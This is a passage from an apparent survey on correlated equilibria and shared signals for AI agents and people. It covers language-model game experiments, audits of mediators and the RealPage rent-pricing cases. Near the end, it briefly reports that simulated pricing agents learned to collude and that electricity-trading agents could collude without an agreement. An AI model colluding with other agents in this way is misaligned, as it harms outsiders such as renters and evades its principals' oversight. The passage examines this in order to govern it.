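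Liu and colleagues also compared the uncorrupted agents' choices with a simple threshold rule. With these payoffs, an agent should hunt stag if the hunt has at least an even chance of success. When the hunt needs three of the five hunters, the agent should join if it thinks each of the others is at least 39 percent likely to join. The simplest version of the rule estimates this probability from the share of stag reports so far in the round. It matched 83 percent of 2,852 choices, and two versions that also use earlier rounds matched about 85 percent. Llama 3.1 8B followed the rule about 62 percent of the time, while several other models followed it 86 to 96 percent of the time.

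These match rates are less impressive than they look, because the models usually chose stag when there was little corruption, and always choosing stag would also match those rounds. The prompt also gave agents the goal of helping the group coordinate and instructed them to consider whether they trusted the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would respond to public reports if each aimed only to maximize its own payoff.

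### Fitting an equilibrium to choices made without a signal

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, start with observed choices and work out how much disobedience a correlated equilibrium must allow in order to fit them. For each action a that a player might hear, they let the expected gain from switching to another action b be as large as some slack γ_a instead of at most zero:

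Σ ρ(a, others' actions) × (payoff from b − payoff from a) ≤ γ_a

Here ρ is the joint probability of the players' actions, and the sum runs over the other players' possible actions. Many distributions satisfy these inequalities, so the theory's prediction is the most evenly spread one, which is unique for given slacks. The slacks are chosen to bring this prediction as close as possible to the data.

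The human data come from twelve two-player games that Selten and Chmura ran with 108 groups of eight people over 200 rounds. For the same games, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian collected 201,600 single decisions from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a smaller version of each. They compared their theory with logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose independently of each other but pick better actions more often. The table shows the average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect fit.

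| Players | Distributions fitted | With correlation and slack | Logit, independent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two language models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| One person and one model | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The first two rows favour the new theory, but they are not evidence that anyone followed a signal. The models answered in separate calls and shared no message that could have correlated their answers. In the third row, no person interacted with a model. The researchers multiplied the frequencies from the two sources, which guarantees independence and favours the logit theory.

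The new theory also has the advantage of being more flexible. In a game with two players and two actions each, three numbers describe the whole joint distribution. The theory has four adjustable slacks, although having to pick the most even distribution limits their effect. The scores measure fit to the same data used to set the slacks. Both theories describe the language models far less well than they describe people.

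The method could be more useful in an experiment with real recommendations, because the fitted slacks would then estimate how much agents were willing to lose by obeying, which a compliance rate doesn't measure.

### Why following is not proof of influence

An agent can do what a message recommends even if the message didn't change her mind. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a situation where this happens easily. A restaurant is either good or bad, and customers arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier customers' choices and gets a private signal that is correct with probability q. Let b be the probability that the restaurant is good, given the earlier choices. A customer's choice depends on her own signal only if b lies between 1 − q and q. Otherwise, the earlier choices outweigh her signal.

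Suppose b is 80 percent and q is 70 percent. The customer will go to the restaurant whatever her signal is. The signal is favourable in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of cases, so an analyst who compared signals with choices would count 62 percent of customers as following the signal, even though it influenced none of them.

In the model, a planner decides how precise each customer's signal will be, at a cost. The planner knows no more than the customers and cannot lie or hide the precision. A planner who wants the restaurant to be full may still gain by making signals less precise. If b is 60 percent and q is 70 percent, customers follow their signals and 46 percent of them stay away. If the planner lowers the precision q to 55 percent, the signal is too weak to outweigh the earlier choices, so everyone goes. The next customer then learns nothing from this choice, so b stays at 60 percent.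 The chance that a customer makes the wrong choice rises from 30 to 40 percent.

Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models acted as planner and customers. The planner behaved broadly as the theory predicts, though the deviations suggest that the models didn't update their beliefs exactly as Bayes's rule requires. A planner that considered what later customers would learn shifted opinion and welfare far more than one that considered only the current customer. These simulations test whether a planner can influence customers through the quality of the information it provides, which simply comparing advice with action would largely miss.

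The corrupted stag hunt is a similar reason for caution. When the software reversed one or two of the five agents' choices, the hidden original choices were better predictors of the other agents' actions than the public reports those agents had read. The agents can't have been following choices they never saw, so they were probably just inclined to choose stag, like the rest of their group.

The direct way to measure influence is to randomise the message. A navigation service could recommend the bridge to some randomly chosen drivers and the tunnel to others on the same morning. Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second take the bridge. If the groups are equal in size, 60 percent of all drivers followed their advice, but recommending the bridge instead of the tunnel raised bridge use by only 20 percentage points.

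However, a random recommendation contains no information about traffic. If drivers knew that such recommendations were common, they would have less reason to follow any recommendation. The service should therefore randomize only a small share of trips, so that "take the bridge" remains almost as informative as before.

### Navigation apps on real roads

Researchers often have to evaluate a service already in use without a randomised trial. *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) uses a detailed traffic simulation of Salt Lake City to compare the app's routes with those users would otherwise have taken. It estimates that users saved an average of 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among users for whom the app found a different route, the estimated savings were 19.5 percent and 3.4 percent.

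If all the savings came from the users whose route changed, and their trips were otherwise typical, the two sets of figures imply that those users made up between a third (6.5/19.5) and a half (1.7/3.4) of the total. The app recommended to the others the route they would have taken anyway. Both groups would appear compliant in a log of the app's recommendations and its users' routes.

Savings for users can also differ from savings for the city. In the commuter example from the previous section, the first users of an app that reported accidents truthfully saved 2.4 minutes, but the advantage vanished when a quarter of commuters had the app. Randomising individual drivers can't measure the effect on the city, because drivers who get the new advice change the traffic for those who don't. The operator would need to switch the advice on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days.

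Such a trial might take a long time. The best private messages in the commuter example shorten the average trip by 0.18 minutes. Suppose that, after allowing for accidents, the average trip still varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the service is on for half of n mornings, the standard error of the comparison is 2/√n minutes. The saving is twice the standard error when n is about 490, or almost two years of working days. A larger effect, such as moving traffic away from the bridge after an accident, would take much less time to detect.

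### Recovering a hidden signal from behaviour

An outsider may see how the population moves but not the messages it received. Imitation learning uses records of agents' behaviour to try to recover the rule they follow. Earlier methods for mean-field games assumed that the records came from a Nash equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues, whose adaptive equilibrium appeared in an earlier section, instead try to recover a policy that depends on an unseen common signal. Their London traffic data gave only weak evidence for such a signal.

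An analyst needs daily data to detect a signal of this kind. In the example of tourists travelling between two cities, an app sends two thirds of them to city L under one signal and one third under the other. Over a year, half of the tourists go to each city, just as they would if every tourist chose at random. The daily shares, however, would cluster around one third and two thirds instead of around one half. Chance alone barely moves the daily share in a large population, so swings of 10 or 20 points must have a common cause.

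That cause needn't be a message. Zhao and colleagues give the example of route recommendations that depend on the weather, but the weather also slows traffic and changes where people want to go. If a statistical method uses only data on behaviour, its estimate of the recommendations' effect could include the effect of the weather itself. The same difficulty arises with rental-pricing software, since rents may move together because of shared advice or demand.

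Learning can also cause swings in traffic without a signal, because commuters who overreact to yesterday's travel times may crowd onto the bridge one day and avoid it the next. The analyst can partly rule this out by checking whether yesterday's flow predicts today's. If a mediator draws a new signal independently each day, past traffic should not fully predict the swings. To separate the effect of a message from that of the weather, the analyst needs days when only one of them changed, for example because the app was down.

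### From a few players to thousands

In experiments, both people and AI models give up control or take advice when this clearly raises their own payoffs. The Salt Lake City estimates are consistent with this, since they concern routes that save the user time. There is much less evidence that agents follow the signals that are best for the sender, because these often leave agents exactly indifferent between following and ignoring them. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects refused advice that satisfied the obedience constraints but made them worse off than Nash play. None of the AI model studies repeats that experiment or tests whether a model obeys private recommendations in a game like chicken.

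The groups are also small. Zhu and Savla's participants took part alone, the game of chicken has two players, and the largest group of language models had five members. In some ways, a large population should be easier to plan for. If each of 100,000 people independently disobeys 10 percent of the time, the share who disobey will rarely be more than 0.2 percentage points away from 10 percent. The sender can allow for that share, whereas a driver at a crossing can't know whether the other driver will ignore the light.

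Copies of the same language model may not make independent errors. If a fifth of the agents run on one model and it misreads an announcement, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. To measure this risk, an experimenter would have to give the same message to many copies of one model and record how often they err together. Testing many models once each wouldn't reveal it.

Some mediators that work for two players would also fail for thousands. Tewolde and colleagues rely on mediators that can stop cooperating if any player refuses to delegate. If each of 100,000 agents independently delegated with probability 99.99 percent, about ten would refuse on a typical day, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. A mediator for a large population therefore has to tolerate some refusals.

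How much disobedience is possible before recommendations stop working depends on the game. On a road, disobedience partly corrects itself. If some commuters who hear "tunnel" take the bridge, the bridge slows down and the others have more reason to stay in the tunnel. There is less room for disobedience in the El Farol bar game. Its best device keeps everyone home on a third of nights and sends half the population to the bar on the other nights, which leaves people who hear "stay" only just willing to obey.

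Suppose 5 percent of the people who hear "stay" go anyway. The bar is then less empty on empty nights, so going costs 1.8 instead of 2. On busy nights it is slightly too full, so going costs 0.1 instead of 0. Someone who hears "stay" thinks the two kinds of night are equally likely, so she expects a cost of 0.95 if she goes and 1 if she stays. Everyone who hears "stay" therefore wants to go. The sender can make them willing to obey again by raising the share of empty nights from 33 to 36 percent, but this raises the average cost from 0.67 to 0.71. A designer therefore needs to estimate how many people will disobey before choosing the share of empty nights.

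Programmed partners let an experimenter cheaply test how a subject's willingness to follow a signal depends on how many others are expected to follow it. The experimenter places a single person or language model in a simulated population of 100,000 and states what share of the others will follow. Repeating this for different shares gives a curve that relates the expected share of followers to the actual share. Suppose 90 percent of subjects follow when all the others do, and the figure falls by 6 points for every 10-point fall in the share of others who follow. If 90 percent follow, only 84 percent will follow the next time, and then about 80 percent. The share settles at 75 percent, where the expected and actual shares are equal, whereas a trial in which all the partners follow would have predicted 90 percent.

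## Deciding who should control signals sent to AI agents

When AI agents reliably follow a signal, its sender can influence thousands of decisions at once. Both what the sender could gain by cheating and whether the agents would notice depend on what the signal provides.

### A common random signal

Suppose AI agents buy clothes for the people in the Suits game, and a public coin toss picks each day's fashion. The agents will follow even a biased coin, since each only wants to match the majority. A sender who sells fashion A can make A come up more often without losing followers, or toss the coin early and stock up before the announcement. Agents can detect bias by counting the results. If A comes up 60 percent of the time, about 100 tosses are usually enough to raise suspicion, but the agents can't tell from the counts who knew the result in advance.

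A public randomness service largely solves both problems. One such service, drand, splits a secret key among several organisations and publishes a new random number at regular intervals. Enough of the organisations must cooperate to produce each number, so a smaller group can neither predict nor choose it. The agents can agree beforehand to wear A if the number is even and B if it is odd.

### Private recommendations without a mediator

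A public number isn't enough when agents must not know each other's recommendations. A mediator who draws the recommendations sees all of them, and could leak them to friends, give friends the better roles, or replace a draw it dislikes. Each agent sees only its own recommendation, so it would struggle to notice any of this.

Players can sometimes replace the mediator. Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities just by talking privately in pairs before they play. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, built on an earlier version of this result to cover players with private information.

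Two players also need encryption, and *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) gives a method. Ann and Bob, who must each yield or insist in the game of chicken, can use it to draw one of the device's three equally likely outcomes as follows.

1. Ann lists the three outcomes, encrypts each player's part separately, shuffles the list and sends it to Bob.
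2. Bob picks an outcome without being able to read it. He disguises the encrypted parts so that Ann can't tell which outcome he picked, and adds a secret number to his own part.
3. Ann decrypts both parts. She learns her own recommendation and sends Bob the other result, which his secret number hides from her.
4. Bob subtracts the secret number and learns his recommendation.

Both also prove, without revealing their secrets, that they followed the steps. Ann could still quit after learning her recommendation, but Bob would then insist, which leaves her with at most 2. She expects at least 4 if she continues, so she has no reason to quit.

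This method assumes the players can't break the encryption, and it doesn't stop them from comparing recommendations afterwards. For 100,000 agents, several independently run servers could do the mediator's work on encrypted data. No server would see the full set of recommendations unless enough of them colluded, but somebody would still have to choose which device the servers run.

### Information about the state

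Cryptography can't replace a sender who knows something that the agents don't. In the earlier example, a sender who wants agents to take action a recommends it on every good day and half of bad days, so a third of the recommendations come on bad days. If the sender secretly switched to recommending action a every day, half of the recommendations would come on bad days, and the sender could get everyone to follow them until they noticed. Agents who later learn whether each day was good or bad could usually detect the switch after about 30 recommendations.

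If the agents never learn the state, they can't check whether the signals about it are accurate. A sender can use cryptography to prove that a message matches a stored sensor reading, but not that the sensor was right. To check the sensor, the agents need a second source, such as an independent sensor or an inspector.

### An audit of the bar device

The sender can publish the rule behind the El Farol bar device, which gives a 1/3 chance of an empty night and a 2/3 chance of a half-full one. But the sender has to hide each night's draw until the bar closes, because the device would stop working if people knew the draw beforehand. This secrecy makes it easier for the sender to draw fewer empty nights than the published rule requires. If the sender cut the share of empty nights from 33 to 30 percent while people still believed the published odds, the average cost would fall from 0.667 to 0.65.

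An auditor who only counted empty nights would need about 1,200 nights, more than three years, for an 80 percent chance of catching this with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A system that made 1,000 draws a day for AI agents would produce that much data in little more than a day. But the right frequency isn't sufficient evidence. A sender who closed the bar exactly every third night would pass the count, but people would soon learn the schedule and ignore "stay" on busy nights.

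A better audit checks how the sender makes each draw.

1. In the morning, the sender picks a secret number (0, 1 or 2) and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, mixed with random padding so that nobody can guess the number. The fingerprint prevents the sender from changing the number later.
2. In the evening, a randomness service publishes a new number. The sender adds it to the secret number and divides by 3. If the remainder is 0, everyone stays home.
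3. The sender gives each person private advice with a digital signature.
4. After the bar closes, the sender reveals the secret number and the padding, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

If the sender can't predict the evening number, each remainder has probability 1/3, whatever secret number the sender picked. Other people can't work out the draw from the evening number alone. A sender who dislikes a draw might still withhold the secret number and blame a computer failure, so the auditor should count every unexplained gap as a violation.

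The auditor must also check that the advice matches the draw. On an empty night, a single signed "go" message proves a mismatch. On a busy night, about half of the people should be told to go, and the auditor can check this to within 3 percentage points by sampling 1,000 people at random.

Who gets the good advice matters too. Suppose the sender always gives "go" to a favoured 10 percent of people on busy nights and fills the remaining places at random. Everyone else now hears "stay" on 56 percent of busy nights instead of 50. For them, "stay" is a stronger sign of a busy night, so they would expect a cost of 0.95 if they went and 1 if they stayed. They would do better to go, so the device fails its obedience constraint even though the 1/3 and 2/3 are right. To rule out such favouritism, the auditor needs records of who received which advice over many nights. She can keep them confidential,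 since the public needs only the fingerprints and secret numbers.

Tip-offs don't appear in any of these records, but they may show up in behaviour. A person with no inside information who hears "stay" is equally likely to face an empty or a busy night. If a group of friends with no inside information ignored this advice on ten separate nights, the chance that all ten would be busy is 1 in 1,024.

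Daily disclosure works here because one night's draw reveals nothing about the next. If a single draw governs a game for months, the sender has to keep it sealed that long, and so may cheat for longer before anyone finds out.

### Rental-pricing software

The closest legal precedent for one sender advising many competitors is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases and occupancy projections, to recommend a rent for each type of flat and to price individual units. The department alleged that built-in rules called guardrails overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up. The lawsuit described in the Illinois Attorney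 General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) also alleges that the company used several strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

Automatic acceptance can sustain a recommendation that landlords would gain by ignoring. Suppose many landlords own 100 flats each. A landlord who charges p dollars a month when the average rent is P lets 120 − 0.08p + 0.04P of them, and an empty flat costs as much to run as a full one. In equilibrium, everyone charges $1,000, lets 80 flats and takes in $80,000 a month. If software recommends $1,100 and everyone complies, each landlord lets 76 flats and takes in $83,600. But a landlord who charges $1,025 while the others charge $1,100 lets 82 flats and takes in $84,050, so the recommendation fails its obedience constraint.

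No other scheme of recommendations, public or private, can raise rents in this example. A landlord's best rent is 750 + 0.25P, where P is the average rent. If the highest rent the sender might recommend is above $1,000, a landlord told to charge it will want to charge less, because the average can't be higher than that rent.

However, a landlord who undercuts the $1,100 recommendation gains only $450 a month, or about half a percent, so even a minor obstacle to overriding the software could keep rents high. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise argues that prices can stay above competitive levels when overriding recommendations is burdensome.

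Estimates of the effect vary widely. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) compared buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software had lower rents and more tenants than similar buildings without it during the 2008–2010 recession, but higher rents and fewer tenants during the recovery. This suggests the software helped landlords respond to the market.

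Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. Where more neighbouring buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. A statistical model of rental demand fitted better if users of the same software maximised their joint profits than if each landlord maximised its own. This did not hold across users of different software, and did not clearly hold after RealPage bought its main rival in 2017. They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million flats, although they give $53 in slides from the same month. They stress that they tested whether prices were consistent with coordination, not whether anyone broke the law.

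The White House estimate is higher, at $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. But it isn't independent evidence, because it uses Calder-Wang and Kim's measures of how renters respond to prices, as the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows. The Council also calculated what coordination would cost without testing whether landlords coordinated.

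Higher rents needn't mean collusion, because better information can change prices even when landlords compete. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome that one-shot competition could produce, whatever each landlord knows. If rents are too high for any such outcome, information alone can't explain them, and landlords must have some way to punish those who undercut.

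RealPage has not admitted wrongdoing. It said that the Council never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), and it has argued in court that its recommendations are protected speech. Newsday notes that landlords are free to reject them. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlords' trade group AAMD, adds that such programs recommend lower rents when flats are empty. The recession data support AAMD's point, but software can respond to the market and still keep rents above the competitive level.

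### Where the RealPage cases stand

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage can no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords override recommendations, and each landlord must set its own conditions for accepting them automatically. A monitor will check compliance for three years and, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, can inspect the company's code and training records.

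A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. In the landlord example, a sender could calculate the $1,100 rent using only public data, so limits on confidential data wouldn't be enough to prevent coordination. The rules on overriding and automatic acceptance address coordination more directly.

Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a Tennessee court approved a settlement of the renters' class action in October. The settlement covers 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, while claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The formula for dividing the money assumes overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the market.

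Several states are still suing RealPage. Around the start of October, a court refused to dismiss the claims against it in a case brought by Illinois and other states. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that New Jersey's case can proceed because the state alleges that all but one of the landlords largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. Monterose (2026), in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, reports that a court in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

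A New York statute bans landlords from setting rents based on software that performs a "coordinating function", but on 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and found that the ban probably restricted too much of it, partly because it covered software that uses only public data. The judge called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The state has asked the court to reconsider. If the court's reasoning is upheld, legislators who want to restrict coordinating signals may have to target confidential data or agreements between competitors, instead of recommendations in general.

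### Choosing who sends the signal

RealPage is one kind of sender, a platform paid by the agents' owners. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Sender | Commitment | Conflict of interest | Ease of audit | Privacy | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weak, since it can update the model | May favour its own products or customers | Low if training hides the signal in the model | May see users' conversations | Every copy of the model |
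| Platform where agents meet | Moderate, if it publishes its rule | Earns money from some of those affected | High if it keeps signed records | Sees all its users' data | Every agent on the platform |
| Public authority | Strong if a law fixes the rule | Political pressure, or closeness to industry | High if its records are open | The state holds the data | The whole population |
| Mediator chosen by the agents' principals | Strong if a contract sets penalties | Serves its clients, not outsiders | High for clients, low for others | Needs only its clients' data | That group of clients |
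| Several competing senders | Mostly reputation | Each wants followers | Moderate, since agents can compare them | Each sees part of the data | One sender's followers |

If the principals, the people or firms for whom the agents act, choose the mediator, they can also replace it. This protects only those who take part in the choice. Landlords, for example, might happily choose a mediator that raises rents. Where a signal affects outsiders such as renters, those outsiders need a say in the rule for sending it or an auditor who works for them.

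A central sender can base everyone's signals on a single random draw, which competing senders can't easily do. Suppose two services each advise half the population about the bar, and each independently uses the 1/3 device for its own clients. Someone who hears "stay" now expects a cost of only 5/6 if she goes, because the other service may have sent a moderate crowd on a night when her own service kept all its clients home. She therefore goes, and both devices fail. She would be willing to stay if a single draw covered the whole population. A central sender is also easier to inspect than thousands of agents that coordinate through private conversations, which Bárány's result suggests they could learn to do.

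Central control is dangerous because one mistake reaches everyone. If one service mistakenly sent all the commuters to the bridge, the average trip would rise from 30 to 50 minutes. If ten services each had a tenth of the commuters and one made that mistake while the others split theirs evenly, the average would rise to only 30.65 minutes. Ten such failures on separate days would cause about a third as much delay as one central failure. The advantage of having separate services disappears if they all run on the same model and fail together. A central sender can also be hard to leave, even after agents discover that it favours someone else.

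The two services at the bar could keep most of both advantages by sharing the draw but delivering their advice separately. They could generate the draw by combining a secret number from each service with a public random number, so neither could choose the result. Each would still have to hide the draw from its clients.

Agents that need a common random signal should therefore use public randomness instead of a sender. Private recommendations require a mediator with sealed draws and an auditor who can see how it allocates them. For information about the state, several independent sources are usually the best protection, unless extra disclosure would cause a harmful rush, as in the bank example.

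### Proposals and rules in force

Most plans for governing AI agents' shared signals are still proposals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A good signal can reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it may also make collusion easier.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes adapting existing measures against cartels to AI agents. A platform could reduce colluding agents' rewards, remove their communication tools or ban them. It could also give immunity to the first agent that reports a scheme, so that each has a reason to betray the others. The paper describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude when there was no penalty, but collusion fell towards zero as the penalty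 for pricing above the market average rose. Colluding agents could raise that average together, so a real regulator would need a benchmark they couldn't raise.

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to know whom to punish. A developer could change 1 percent of a banned agent and release it under a new name. Platforms also need to distinguish harmful collusion from useful coordination, though both can use the same techniques. A device that spreads people more evenly across crowded and empty nights could also be used to coordinate which flats landlords leave empty.

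Better records could help auditors check whether a mediator favours one company's agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems that link actions to particular agents or their users, which would give auditors such records. The proposed systems would also help agents make binding commitments, and detect and remedy harm.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes combining legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight for agents that negotiate copyright licences. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines scenarios in which agents that trade electricity follow one another or learn to collude without an agreement. The scenarios show how such failures could happen, but not how often they would.

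Existing rules come mainly from competition law. Idowu and colleagues cite a precedent for limiting public signals. In 2016, the European Commission made container-shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, because these could help the companies coordinate without a private agreement.

New York still bans helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). From July 2027, New Jersey will prohibit landlords from paying for certain coordinating services. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department does not bind other companies that sell pricing software. Of these measures, the settlement comes closest to requiring the kind of audit described for the bar, but the monitor's term is three years, which the department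 can extend by at most 18 months.
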